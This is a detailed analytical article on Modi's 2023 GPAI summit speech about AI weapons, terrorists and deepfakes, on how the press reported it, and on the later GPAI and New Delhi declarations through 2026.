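# Modi's 2023 GPAI summit speech on AI weapons, terrorists and deepfakes

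## What was the GPAI summit, and what had Modi said about AI before it?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental body where governments and outside experts work together on the responsible use of AI. The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, opened its 2023 summit, held in New Delhi from 12 to 14 December. He warned that AI weapons could reach terrorist organisations, called deepfakes a challenge for the world and asked for a global framework for the ethical use of AI, as NDTV reported in *Several Positive Impacts But* (2023). He had raised all three subjects before, speaking in 2020 about non-state actors using AI as a weapon, proposing a framework for AI governance in September 2023 and discussing deepfakes twice that November.

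A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Modi wanted his global framework to include protocols for testing and deploying such models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023). An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Modi's phrase, in the official English wording, was "AI-equipped weapons", which he did not define. It is broader than "autonomous weapons" because it would also cover a drone that steers itself with AI while a person decides when to fire.

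### What GPAI could and could not do

Canada and France conceived GPAI during their presidencies of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. Fourteen countries, including India, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, launched it with the European Union on 15 June 2020. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they pledged to bridge the gap between theory and practice in AI by supporting research and applied work. They created four expert working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The first urgent task was to find out how AI could help against COVID-19. The secretariat was based in Paris at the OECD, an organisation of mostly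 wealthy countries that had published AI principles the year before.

By December 2023 GPAI had 29 members (28 countries and the European Union), all listed in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. It has since joined forces with the OECD and grown to 46 countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. China was not a member, as the former Indian ambassador Rajiv Bhatia pointed out in Gateway House's *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration* (2023), so any global rules made there would be made without one of the largest developers of AI. Applicants had to endorse the OECD's principles, which include respect for human rights and democratic values, and the existing members then decided whether to admit them.

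A different government served as GPAI's lead chair each year, supported by the previous and next chairs. India hosted the December 2023 summit just before its year as lead chair, which was 2024 according to NeGD, the Indian government's e-governance division. Bhatia mistakenly calls the New Delhi meeting "inaugural", though he also mentions the previous summit, in Japan.

GPAI was then governed by its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which members had approved in Tokyo in November 2022. Experts did most of the work. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and there could be no more than six per member, or 174 in late 2023. They proposed projects and, once the governments had approved these, produced reports, datasets, software tools and practical recommendations. Ministers met once a year to admit members and choose themes for the experts, and could also issue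 public statements. If any member objected to a decision, it needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

GPAI membership carried no legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law. A government could leave by sending a letter, and the heaviest penalty for ignoring the shared principles was loss of membership. A GPAI ministerial declaration is therefore a political statement. Other governments and the press can treat it as a commitment, but no court or inspector enforces it.

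Paragraph 7 of the same rules required GPAI to concentrate on applying AI and putting existing principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and excluded work on "issues of national defence". The global framework for the ethical use of AI that Modi would call for is a high-level norm by any ordinary reading. It is less clear whether the defence clause covered keeping AI weapons away from terrorists, since it does not mention terrorism and one could argue that this is a matter for police and export controls. However, none of the four founding working groups focused on weapons. Modi's requests made sense as an appeal to the governments in the hall, but they would have had to act on most of them outside GPAI.

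### The idea of a global framework

Modi had linked AI with armed non-state groups three years earlier. On 5 October 2020, less than four months after India helped to found GPAI, he opened an online summit called RAISE 2020 (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment). His speech, published in full in the Embassy of India, Cairo's *Text of PM's address at the inauguration* (2020), is mostly about farming, health care, schooling and India's many languages. Near the end he called for transparent algorithms and for accountability, and added, "We must protect the world against weaponisation of AI by Non-State Actors." He gave no example and proposed no measure before moving on to human creativity. But his office included the sentence in its official summary, the Prime Minister's Office's *India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and posted it on Twitter the same day.

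Modi proposed the framework later, during India's year as president of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies. In August 2023, shortly before the G20 leaders met in New Delhi, he had called on businesses and governments to work together for the ethical use of AI, according to NDTV. At the summit's closing session on 10 September (Lokmat Times, *Framework needed for responsible AI governance, global standards for crypto currency regulation*, 2023), he told the other leaders that the G20 had adopted principles on AI in 2019 and now needed to take one more step. He proposed "a framework for Responsible Human-Centric AI governance" and promised that India would make suggestions for it, according to the official text from the Prime Minister's Office. He did not say what the framework should contain or whether it should be binding.

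The G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration, reproduced by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, contains no such framework. Its passage on AI lists issues that governments must address, including human rights, transparency, fairness, safety, human oversight, bias and privacy. The leaders agreed to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". Their concrete commitments were modest: they reaffirmed the 2019 principles, agreed to share information on how they use AI in the digital economy, chose a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also considers risks, and promised to promote responsible AI for the UN's development goals.

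That passage does not mention deepfakes or weapons. In September 2023, the G20 leaders addressed terrorism separately from AI, in a section that condemned it in all its forms and expressed concern about the trafficking of small arms. The only new technologies they mentioned there were financial ones, such as virtual assets that could help fund terrorists.

Weapons came up again in early November, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Delegates from 28 countries attended, along with guests such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state (a junior minister) for electronics and information technology, joined a ministerial round table there on the risks of frontier AI. He also called for a coordinated global response to people who might build unsafe models and do harm with them.

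Back in Delhi on 3 November, Chandrasekhar told reporters that countries agreed on the need for a global framework against harms to users, by which he meant disruption of work, loss of privacy, "non-criminal harms" and the weaponisation of AI (Mishra and Lele, 2023, *Hopeful of global AI safety rules in 6-8 months*). Governments would first discuss the framework at the GPAI summit in New Delhi. He hoped it would be in place within six to eight months, by about the time of the next AI safety summit in South Korea. Asked again about the timetable, he shortened it to between three and six months. He said that for ministers to spend three years on intellectual debate was "certainly not the Indian approach".

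His two answers put the agreement somewhere between early February and early July 2024. Even the later date was ambitious, given what governments had signed. In the part of the Bletchley Declaration that Mishra and Lele quote, the signatories resolved to sustain an inclusive global dialogue and continue research on frontier AI safety, but they did not promise common rules. Chandrasekhar's reported remarks included weaponisation in a list, but did not specify whose use of AI weapons worried him or mention terrorists.

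### Deepfakes in the news, and the garba video

Deepfakes were in the news in India before the summit. In November 2023 a deepfake video of Rashmika Mandanna, a popular film actor, spread widely on social media. It led to a police case and action by the information technology ministry, according to the news agency PTI's report in Daily Excelsior, *Modi says deepfakes can trigger big crisis*. Doctored images of other film stars followed, including Katrina Kaif, Alia Bhatt and Priyanka Chopra Jones. Bhatia also saw a political danger, because India was to hold parliamentary elections in 2024. Modi was already a popular subject of deepfakes, mostly in fun. Nover's *Deepfake it till you make it* describes songs in an AI imitation of his voice that were widespread on Instagram, including a Bollywood cover played 3.4 million times.

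Modi spoke about deepfakes on 17 November, at a Diwali gathering for journalists at the headquarters of his party, the BJP. He said they could cause a big crisis and stoke discontent in a society as diverse as India's, because people tend to trust whatever looks like media and a very large section of the public cannot check it independently. He asked the journalists to help educate people. He had also urged the makers of ChatGPT to attach a warning to deepfakes, like the health warning on a cigarette packet. Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023) quotes him as saying that he made the request to Altman in person and that Altman agreed the technology could do harm.

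His example was a video he had recently seen that appeared to show him dancing the garba, a folk dance from his home state of Gujarat. "It looked real," he said, but he had last danced the garba at school. *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip* (Naik, 2023) quotes him more bluntly: "I have been a victim of a deep fake video."

The clip was real footage of Vikas Mahante, who appears at events as Modi's double. Gandhi (2023) had identified him eight days before Modi spoke, in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, a fact-check for the Indian site BOOM. Mahante had posted a video from a Diwali fair in London, and its background and the clothes of the people in it matched the viral clip exactly. On 13 October, one of the organisers had posted an invitation on Facebook with his photograph, for an event at Harrow Leisure Centre on 4 and 5 November. Mahante gave BOOM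 more pictures and told the site, "The person in the viral video is me."

Alt News' *No, man performing garba in viral video is not PM Narendra Modi* reaches the same conclusion, largely through its own reporting. Its reporter compared Mahante's outfit in the two videos, found a promoter's poster advertising a "Duplicate Modiji", and confirmed the identification with Mahante's team. The Quint's *Man Playing Garba in Viral Video Is Not PM Modi* adds little, since the site took Mahante's confirmation from BOOM and had at first placed the dance in Mumbai. The invitation is strong evidence because it announced Mahante's appearance more than three weeks before the clip began to spread.

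The video Modi meant was almost certainly the film of Mahante, though the English versions of his remarks differ. *PM Modi addresses Diwali Milan programme at BJP HQ, New Delhi* (2023), on his own website, narendramodi.in, has him "singing a Garba song", and *'Misuse of AI problematic,' says PM Modi amid surge in deepfake videos* (Adhikari, 2023) has nearly the same wording. AI imitations of his singing did exist. But his comment about his schooldays fits a dance far better than a song, Tandon in *The Tribune* quotes him as "shown doing garba", and Naik identifies the clip as the one in which he seems to dance with a group of women.

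The prime minister's best-known example of a deepfake involved no AI, so the warning label he wanted from OpenAI would not have helped. His other point is better supported, because many people did take the dancer for Modi, and some shared the clip with admiration. Alt News found that one user who praised his dancing on 8 November even added the hashtags "deepfake" and "RashmikaMandanna". By then the Mandanna case had made people ready to suspect AI in any odd video of a famous person, and Modi seems to have made the same assumption.

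On 22 November he raised the subject at a G20 leaders' meeting held by video link. "India firmly believes that we should work together on global regulation of A.I.," he said, according to the English text on narendramodi.in, *Prime Minister's Inaugural Statement at the Virtual G20 Summit* (2023). He spoke of the danger deepfakes pose to society and individuals, and announced that India would host the GPAI summit the following month "with this approach". He also condemned terrorism, in a passage about the war between Israel and Hamas, but did not connect it with AI, as he would three weeks later when he spoke to the GPAI delegates.

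## What did Modi say, and how accurately was it reported?

Modi spent most of the speech on what AI could do for India and who should share the benefits. The official English text, on the prime minister's website PMIndia, is about 1,700 words. He covers both the dangers and the global framework in one paragraph of about 290 words, the seventh of eleven. That paragraph has one sentence on deepfakes and two on terrorists.

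Modi began by welcoming the delegates and advising "great caution". He then described India's young AI researchers, a new chatbot that tells farmers the status of their applications and payments, and a planned AI mission that would provide computing power for start-ups and promote AI in farming, health care and education. He said that unequal access to technology had made existing inequalities worse in the last century, and that humanity should not repeat the blunder. He also said that data and algorithms needed to be transparent and free from bias, and that Global South countries needed to see that they had a crucial role in developing AI. After the paragraph on dangers, he asked the experts a series of questions, and he finished with India's languages, including Sanskrit, and the missing volumes of Vedic mathematics.

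### The paragraph on dangers

Modi began this part of the speech by saying that AI could become the most significant tool of development in the 21st century, but could also "play the greatest role in destroying" the century. He did not explain how, but he listed several dangers. He said the challenge of deepfakes was "in front of the whole world today". He gave no example, although he had told journalists about the garba video less than four weeks earlier. Next he mentioned, in one sentence, cyber security, data theft and terrorists getting access to AI tools. He then warned that the impact on global security would be huge if "AI equipped weapons reach terrorist organizations".

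Modi treated terrorists using AI tools and terrorists having AI-equipped weapons as one problem, though they are different. The tool could be a chatbot or an image generator that anyone can use on a phone, while the weapon is a physical object that the group has to build, buy or steal. He did not name a terrorist group, a type of weapon or a case in which either thing had happened.

He then said countries needed to discuss the matter and agree on "a concrete plan on how to prevent misuse of AI". He said "that is why" India had proposed a framework for AI governance during its G20 presidency. This explanation gave the proposal a clearer purpose than it had in September, when he left its contents open. He also said all G20 members had reached an understanding about the risks of AI, which is a generous reading of their declaration.

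Finally, he argued that countries should work together on a global framework for the ethical use of AI, just as they have agreements and protocols on other international issues. He urged them not to waste "even one moment" and to finish "within a given time limit", but did not say what the limit was. In November, his junior minister, Chandrasekhar, had told reporters that he hoped for an agreement within months.

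### The proposals

The framework would include "protocols for testing and deployment of high-risk or frontier AI tools", meaning agreed steps that developers of the riskiest or most capable systems would follow before releasing them. Modi did not say who would run the tests, what would count as failing or whether anyone could block a release. He then asked the experts how much testing a tool needs before it goes on the market and which data sets could be used to train and test it, so he evidently regarded the details as open.

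He also asked whether developers could add a "software watermark" to show that AI had generated a piece of information or a product. The idea resembles the warning label he had urged the makers of ChatGPT to add. At the summit, he said the watermark would let people who use AI-generated information know its limitations. That reason applies better to someone reading a chatbot's answers than to the victim of a forgery. Someone who makes a deepfake to deceive has good reason to choose a tool that adds no watermark, or to remove it afterwards. Modi did not connect the watermark with deepfakes, though several reporters and readers may have.

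Modi proposed the audit for India, not for the global framework. He asked experts in the central and state governments whether they could set up a system to sort AI tools into red, yellow and green "based on their capabilities". He did not say what would happen to a red tool. Capability is also only a rough guide to danger, since an excellent translation model might be rated red while a crude program for imitating voices was rated green. The Indian site Jaano Junction, in an unsigned report that may be a repost, reported that Modi asked for categories of risk and harm instead. That would arguably be better, but "capabilities" appears in the official text, the government's press release and the longer of two reports by the news agency PTI.

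Modi also asked the same officials to consider whether they could use data from government schemes to make decisions and to train AI. He asked whether there could be a standard AI curriculum for the whole world and an institution to ensure "resilient employment". He presented all of these as ideas that had popped into his mind while talking to experts, not as government policy.

### Would testing rules keep weapons from terrorists?

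If every developer of frontier AI followed the protocols Modi wanted, testers might find that a chatbot gives useful advice on making explosives, and the company could fix the fault or hold the model back. This would reduce the risk from terrorists with AI tools, at least where the company keeps the model on its own servers and can refuse a user.

It would do much less about AI-equipped weapons. The software that lets a small drone follow a target can be far less advanced than frontier AI, and a group can capture or buy a finished weapon without having to pass a test. Governments usually try to keep arms from terrorists with export controls, guarded stockpiles, police work and the tracing of parts. Modi mentioned none of these. He was talking about "high-risk" AI tools that companies release on the market, though the term could be stretched to include the software in weapons.

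In fairness, this was an opening address. GPAI (2023) scheduled the inaugural session for 17:00 to 18:30 on the first day, just before a closed meeting of its Executive Council, with two more days of the summit to follow. A head of government opening a summit raises concerns and leaves the details to the delegates. Modi asked for a concrete plan and did not claim to have one. India was also about to chair GPAI for a year, so he could expect his government to return to the subject. According to Jaano Junction, his information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped for a consensus on how to regulate AI by the end of the summit.

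This defence is stronger for frontier AI than for weapons. The PMIndia press release gives examples of the sessions to come: AI and global health, education and skills, data governance, and a workshop on machine learning. None concerns weapons or terrorism, and Modi did not suggest another forum for delegates to take up his warning.

### The original words

Modi almost certainly spoke in Hindi. PMIndia does not state the language, but two of the posts from his Twitter account that day are in Hindi, and the news agencies' quotations differ as separate translations do. No Hindi transcript seems to be online. Oneindia News (2023) posted a video of the passage, about three and a half minutes long, with an English transcript. The transcript appears to be machine-made, because it ends with an invitation to visit a website, the sort of line that transcription software adds when nobody is speaking.

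The official translator wrote "AI equipped weapons". PTI wrote "AI-laced weapons" (reproduced in Business Standard's *GPAI summit*, 2023), and ANI, another Indian news agency, wrote "AI weapons" (*Global Partnership on AI*, 2023). PTI's word is odd because "laced" in English usually describes something like a drink with poison added. It may echo the Hindi word *lais*, which means "equipped". If so, PTI and the official translator were working from the same phrase, and both understood it to mean a weapon with AI in it.

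The sentence in the Oneindia transcript begins "If AI becomes a weapon for terrorist organizations". This is much wider, since it would cover a terrorist group that used AI to write propaganda or break into a computer network. ANI's "AI weapons" could mean either. The official version is probably closer to what Modi said, because PTI supports it and machine transcripts are generally unreliable, but someone would have to transcribe the Hindi to be sure.

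Three other versions of the speech suggest that the English translation from Modi's office understates his warning about terrorists. The translation describes a "major threat" to cyber security but calls terrorists' access to AI tools only an "issue", alongside data theft. In PTI's report, AI tools in terrorists' hands pose "a big threat". ANI and the Oneindia transcript agree with PTI on this, though their wording differs elsewhere.

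### How the government summarised the speech

The press release plays down the warnings further. It opens with nine quotations from the speech, on subjects such as India's "AI innovation spirit", transparency, the watermark and the audit, and none of them mentions terrorists or deepfakes. The body of the release does list deepfakes, cyber security, data theft and terrorist organisations getting hold of AI tools, and adds that Modi stressed the need for "countermeasures", but it leaves out AI-equipped weapons. *India is committed to responsible and ethical use of AI* (2023), on the prime minister's personal site, narendramodi.in, puts the same nine quotations above the full text of the speech, which includes the sentence on AI-equipped weapons.

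PMIndia also reproduces thirteen posts about the speech from the Twitter accounts of Modi and his office. Neither threat appears in the text of these posts. The closest is a general remark that AI's negative aspects are a matter of concern. In 2020, by contrast, his office tweeted his one sentence about non-state actors.

The release also contains an outright mistake. Modi asked for protocols on the testing and *deployment* of frontier AI, but the release has "testing and development". Rules on deployment apply when a company makes a system available to users, whereas rules on development would apply while the company is still building and training it, even if it is never released. PTI and the Oneindia transcript both have "deployment", which also fits Modi's question about testing a product before it goes on the market. Anyone who relied on the release would think he had asked for considerably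 more control over AI companies than he did.

Some of the press relied on the release. NE Herald's *Need to develop countermeasures to deal with challenges related to deepfake* repeats the release's account of the G20 proposal almost word for word, and its headline comes from the official paraphrase, not from the full text.

### What the press got wrong

PTI's report was the most accurate of the news accounts and the most widely republished. Rediff Money's *PM Modi Calls for Global AI Framework* (2023) carries a longer version from the same evening, which adds the watermark, the audit and Sanskrit in phrases PTI took from the government's release. D'Cruze's *'AI tools falling in hands of terrorists pose big threat'* (2023), published by Business Today the next morning, uses PTI's quotations. These outlets reported the warning fairly but made it seem a larger part of the speech than it was,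 because PTI opened with terrorists and Modi had spent only about forty words on them.

ANI was less careful. It paraphrased Modi as warning of what would happen "if AI enables arms to reach the hands of terror groups", which implies that AI would help terrorists obtain weapons. The quotation in the next paragraph of ANI's report contradicts this, because it refers to terrorists getting "AI weapons". ANI also credited Modi with explaining that deepfakes can purposefully spread false information, but this explanation is not in the official text. India TV (2023), which drew on ANI, repeated it as something he had pointed to "specifically".

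ANI also turned a hope about values in the opening into another warning. In the official text, Modi hoped that ideas from the summit would protect and guide humanity's fundamental values. ANI quotes him as hoping that they would safeguard the world from the risks posed by "the darker aspects of AI".

The addition most likely to mislead is in NDTV's report. Inside the quotation marks, after the words "AI weapons", NDTV has a bracketed note explaining that Modi was referring to autonomous weapons. Nothing in the official text supports the note, and a reader who trusts NDTV will think that Modi gave a narrower and more futuristic warning than he did. Ghosh's *Modi reiterates concern over AI threat, despite ‘several positive impacts’*, for India Weekly, has the same note in the same place, along with most of NDTV's other quotations, so the two reports do not confirm each other.

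NDTV seems to have translated in a hurry. It renders the government's slogan *Sabka Saath, Sabka Vikas* (roughly "together with all, development for all") as "everyone's support, everyone's department". More seriously, both NDTV and Ghosh quote Modi as wanting a global framework "among G20 countries". In the official text, he mentions the G20 only because India had made its earlier proposal there, and he addresses the new appeal to the whole world. Most countries do not belong to the G20, so the quoted wording would change which countries he was asking to sign.

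Jaano Junction made a similar mistake about the deadline. It quotes Modi as saying that "we must complete the global framework within this year", which on 12 December would have left nineteen days. He did say that few days of the year remained, but only to urge haste. According to both PTI and the official text, he asked only for a set time limit. The Jaano Junction report also omits the weapons, saying only that terrorists "have AI tools".

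The most alarming version was Kalinga TV's *AI in wrong hands can destroy the 21st century* (2023). The headline omits the hopeful half of Modi's contrast, and the article quotes him as saying that AI can "easily" destroy the century. The word "easily" does not appear in the official text or in PTI's or ANI's reports. Kalinga TV also says the G20 agreed that there should be protocols for AI, but it was Modi who asked for them.

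### Which warning made the news

Indian outlets emphasized different parts of the speech. PTI and Business Today led with terrorists, while ANI led with deepfakes and India TV listed deepfakes first among the dangers. NDTV began with deepfakes but soon turned to misuse "particularly by terrorists". BOOM's *PM Modi Inaugurates GPAI Summit In New Delhi* opened with computing power and inclusion, and its headline is about "Inclusive And Ethical AI Development". BOOM's headline describes the whole speech better than the others do.

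The speech attracted little attention abroad. Khaleej Times, in the United Arab Emirates, ran PTI's report as *Indian PM Modi calls for global framework for ethical use of AI* (2023), with "AI-laced weapons" in the subheading. Patel's *India calls for global framework to combat AI threats to global security* (2023), written for MLex, a subscription service on regulation, used "AI-powered weapons". Reuters, AFP, Bloomberg and the BBC do not appear to have covered the speech, though one of them may have run a short item that is now hard to find.

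Deccan Herald's page for Bhaumik's *PM Modi calls for global framework for ethical use of AI* has a headline, photograph and date (12 December 2023) from the GPAI summit, but the article text is about the AI Action Summit in Paris. It describes the United States and the United Kingdom refusing to sign a declaration that India, France and China supported, and quotes J. D. Vance as US vice president. Those events took place in February 2025, fourteen months after Modi spoke in New Delhi.

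## What did the New Delhi Declaration say, and what became of the global framework?

On 13 December 2023, the day after Modi's speech, GPAI's ministers adopted a declaration that contains neither of his warnings and commits nobody to a global framework. India's government continued to promise or request common rules, and Modi was still asking for shared AI standards in June 2026. By early December 2026, countries had not agreed on the kind of global framework he described.

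The press called the ministers' text the New Delhi Declaration. It is easily confused with three other documents that have nearly the same name. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists two of the four because GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi twice.

| Document | Date | Who adopted or endorsed it |
|---|---|---|
| G20 New Delhi Leaders' Declaration | September 2023 | Leaders of the G20 |
| GPAI 2023 Ministerial Declaration | 13 December 2023 | Ministers of GPAI's 29 members |
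| 2024 GPAI New Delhi Declaration | 3–4 July 2024 | Ministers of GPAI's members |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

### The ministers' text

GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) is about two pages long and has 14 numbered paragraphs. Six deal mainly with GPAI itself. In these, the ministers thanked Japan, India and the experts, promised to publicise GPAI's work and said they wanted more members, especially poorer countries. The ministers also reaffirmed the OECD's principles and noted the year's other agreements on AI, including the Bletchley Declaration.

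In paragraph 6, the ministers listed risks including misinformation and disinformation, unemployment, opaque or unfair systems, threats to democratic values and human rights, and the need to protect personal data and intellectual property. They did not mention terrorists, weapons, deepfakes or watermarks anywhere in the declaration. They also did not use the term "frontier AI", but they wrote about "advanced AI systems", first as a source of growth, innovation and jobs.

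"Disinformation" covers some deepfakes, such as a forged speech by a candidate. It is a less good fit for the doctored images of film stars that had alarmed India in November, because those mainly harm the woman shown. Nothing in the declaration matches Modi's warning about terrorists even that closely. Paragraph 8 refers to "robust protection of rights, safety, and security", which could include keeping AI from terrorists but could also cover many other aims.

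In paragraph 3 of the declaration, the ministers undertook to keep working on safe AI "within our respective jurisdictions", developing regulations, policies and standards "as appropriate". This leaves each government to decide what to regulate, which is nearly the opposite of the global framework Modi had asked for. Paragraph 8 comes closer, because there the ministers supported working together to develop "risk management frameworks and governance mechanisms", at the end of a list that starts with knowledge and skills. But they set no deadline and asked nobody to draft anything. Modi had wanted protocols for testing AI before its release. The nearest thing in the declaration is the word "testbeds", in a list of resources that researchers should be able to use.

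India had more success with the hopeful half of the speech. The ministers supported its plan to use its year as lead chair to widen access to computing power, datasets, algorithms and software. They also made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI, with AI to help farmers raise production, protect the soil and cope with drought and floods. Modi had talked about both subjects the day before. India evidently had some influence on the text, so either it did not press for the warnings or other members did not want them.

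The speech could hardly have changed the declaration much. Modi spoke on the evening of 12 December, and the declaration's cover is marked "Action required: For approval", so officials had probably settled most of the wording by then. GPAI's rules excluded national defence, so a paragraph on AI-equipped weapons would also have been awkward, though one on deepfakes would not have been.

### What Chandrasekhar and the press made of it

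Chandrasekhar, the junior minister who had promised global rules within months, told reporters that the ministers had met for four and a half hours and adopted the declaration unanimously. PTI's account of the briefing appeared in Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). He said that members would work together under it on AI applications "in healthcare, agriculture and many other areas". The declaration has a long paragraph on agriculture but does not mention healthcare.

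He also said that GPAI would play a "leadership and central role" in how the framework for AI developed. The declaration only committed ministers to positioning GPAI as an initiative with "a key role", which is an ambition rather than an agreed division of work. PTI reported from the same briefing that GPAI would set broad principles and guardrails over the next few months and might hold a mid-term meeting to discuss them. None of this is in the declaration, though ministers may have agreed on it verbally, and they did meet again in July.

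PTI went further still in its opening sentence, reporting that members had pledged to "create a global governance framework for safe and trusted AI". The declaration contains no such pledge, but anyone who read only the beginning of the report would have thought that Modi got his framework within a day. Further down, PTI corrected that impression by repeating paragraph 3 almost in full, including the words about respective jurisdictions.

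The declaration's text was soon public. PTI quoted two sentences of paragraph 6 on 13 December, and The Hindu also quoted from the declaration. Yet Bhatia, the former ambassador, wrote in Gateway House on 21 December that the text was not in the public domain. GPAI's copy is dated 14 December and labelled "Unclassified", though it may have gone online later. Bhatia relied on Chandrasekhar for part of his summary and repeated the line about healthcare.

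### The framework promised for mid-2024

In the spring Chandrasekhar renewed his promise. *AI Framework to Be Presented by July* (2024), a note by the Indian law firm King Stubb & Kasiva, reports him saying that by June or July 2024 India would present the frameworks it was helping to shape. He linked this to a GPAI summit in the middle of the year, where countries from the Global South would have a say. His basic principle was that every platform must be legally accountable for any harm it causes or enables, and that none should enable crime. It is hard to tell from the note whether he meant Indian regulations, a global agreement or both.

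Ministers met in New Delhi on 3 July, within Chandrasekhar's timetable. Jitin Prasada, by then the junior minister for information technology, chaired the meeting. The declaration, published by GPAI (2024), contains no set of guardrails and nothing on the legal liability of platforms. About half of its 19 paragraphs concern GPAI's own organisation. India's Ministry of Electronics & IT's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) accurately describes the outcome as a consensus on GPAI's "future vision", which is not what Chandrasekhar had promised.

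The list of risks did grow. In paragraph 2 the ministers acknowledged risks "related to safety and security and potential malicious uses", along with threats to children's wellbeing and the environment. "Malicious uses" would include a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a bomb, or someone making a deepfake to ruin a person. The phrase is closer to Modi's warnings than anything in the 2023 Declaration, but the ministers did not name terrorists or agree on a measure against them.

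Their main decision was to combine GPAI with the OECD's work on AI. All OECD members and GPAI countries would take part as equals under the GPAI name, the two organisations' expert groups would merge, and new members would need everyone's consent. Less than seven months earlier, the ministers had pledged to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". The 2024 text refers to that pledge three paragraphs before announcing the partnership.

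The merger gave GPAI more members and a firmer institutional base, but did not make it a rule-making body. Ministers meeting in Belgrade that December confirmed, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", that its official name was still GPAI. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they promised analysis and best practices on subjects such as employment, data protection, biotechnology and farming. The declaration does not mention weapons or terrorism. It is the last one on the OECD's list of GPAI declarations.

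### Modi's global compact

Modi raised the use of AI for terrorism again at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 23 November 2025. He called for "a global compact on AI" with human oversight, transparency, safety built into the design and "strict prohibitions on the use of AI for deepfakes, crime, and terrorist activities". The quotations come from the Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit* (2025), which is labelled an approximate translation of his Hindi remarks. He also said that AI systems affecting human life, security or public trust must be auditable, and that people must remain responsible for decisions.

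This is the strongest version of his proposal. In 2023 he wanted testing protocols and a plan to prevent misuse. Now he wanted bans, and he put deepfakes and terrorism in the same sentence. But he had also moved from weapons to "activities", a term that could cover propaganda and fraud as well as armed drones.

Terrorists already break the law, so a ban on their use of AI would help mainly by obliging governments to make such use a crime, share evidence and perhaps hold suppliers responsible. A strict ban on deepfakes, taken literally, would also cover the comic songs that imitate Modi's voice. Modi did not say who would negotiate the compact or when, but he invited every G20 country to an AI summit that India would host three months later, which looked like a natural place to begin.

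### The February 2026 summit

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Earlier hosts had concentrated on frontier risks and safety. India put more emphasis on development and practical uses, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

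In his address on 19 February, as published by PMINDIA, Modi did not call for a compact or mention terrorists or weapons. He said some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and added, "India does not see fear in AI." In 2023 he had warned that AI could play the greatest role in destroying the century. He still expressed some concern, comparing AI with nuclear power, which can destroy as well as help, and asking for more care over children's safety. But he was also inviting companies to design and develop their products in India, which gave him a reason to sound cheerful. The summit brought in more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026).

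Modi still warned about deepfakes, which he said were "destabilizing open societies", and called for global standards, watermarks and labels to show which content is real and which comes from AI. In 2023 he had compared such a label to the health warning on a cigarette packet. This time he compared it to the nutrition label on food, which gives shoppers information rather than a warning.

He also argued for open code, saying that "millions of young minds" could make shared systems safer. This is reasonable, because outsiders can find faults that a company has missed. But he did not discuss the trade-off, which is that openness can also help the terrorists he had warned about earlier. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot refuse a particular user, and a terrorist group can run the model on its own computers and remove the safeguards.

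At a separate session for leaders, Modi made three suggestions for the ethical use of AI, reproduced in PMINDIA's *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*. He said companies should make their safety rules visible, like a glass box instead of a black box. He also said AI needs clear human values, citing the thought experiment of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. Finally, he called for a "global trusted data framework" so that developers would train AI on secure, balanced and reliable data. Unlike the global framework he proposed in 2023, it would not govern the release of dangerous systems.

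The summit's declaration, in the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not mention deepfakes, terrorism or weapons, or use the word "risk". The word "voluntary" appears ten times, describing things such as guiding principles, a network of scientific institutions and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI. On security, the participants recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures" and said that a deeper understanding remained important. The only document they called a framework is a "voluntary and non-binding" charter to promote access to AI resources.

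Outlook Business nevertheless summarised the declaration as "establishing global framework for trusted AI", much as PTI had overstated the GPAI text in 2023.

The declaration does have broad support. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements on 21 February, and the official list has since grown to 92. The list includes China, which never belonged to GPAI, as well as Russia, Iran, Ukraine and Israel. It also includes the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. The weak wording probably helped. AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) reported that the American delegation warned against centralised control of AI during the summit. The United States would very likely not have endorsed a text with binding duties.

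In June 2026 Modi spoke about AI at the G7 summit in Evian, France. He asked for systems that are safe by design, common standards and testing frameworks for deployment, global cooperation against "deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud", and benefits for the Global South. The testing frameworks are close to the protocols he had wanted in 2023. He also said that democratic countries should have access to AI models that can protect their critical infrastructure. That is a narrower group than in February, when he had wanted to share AI with the whole world.

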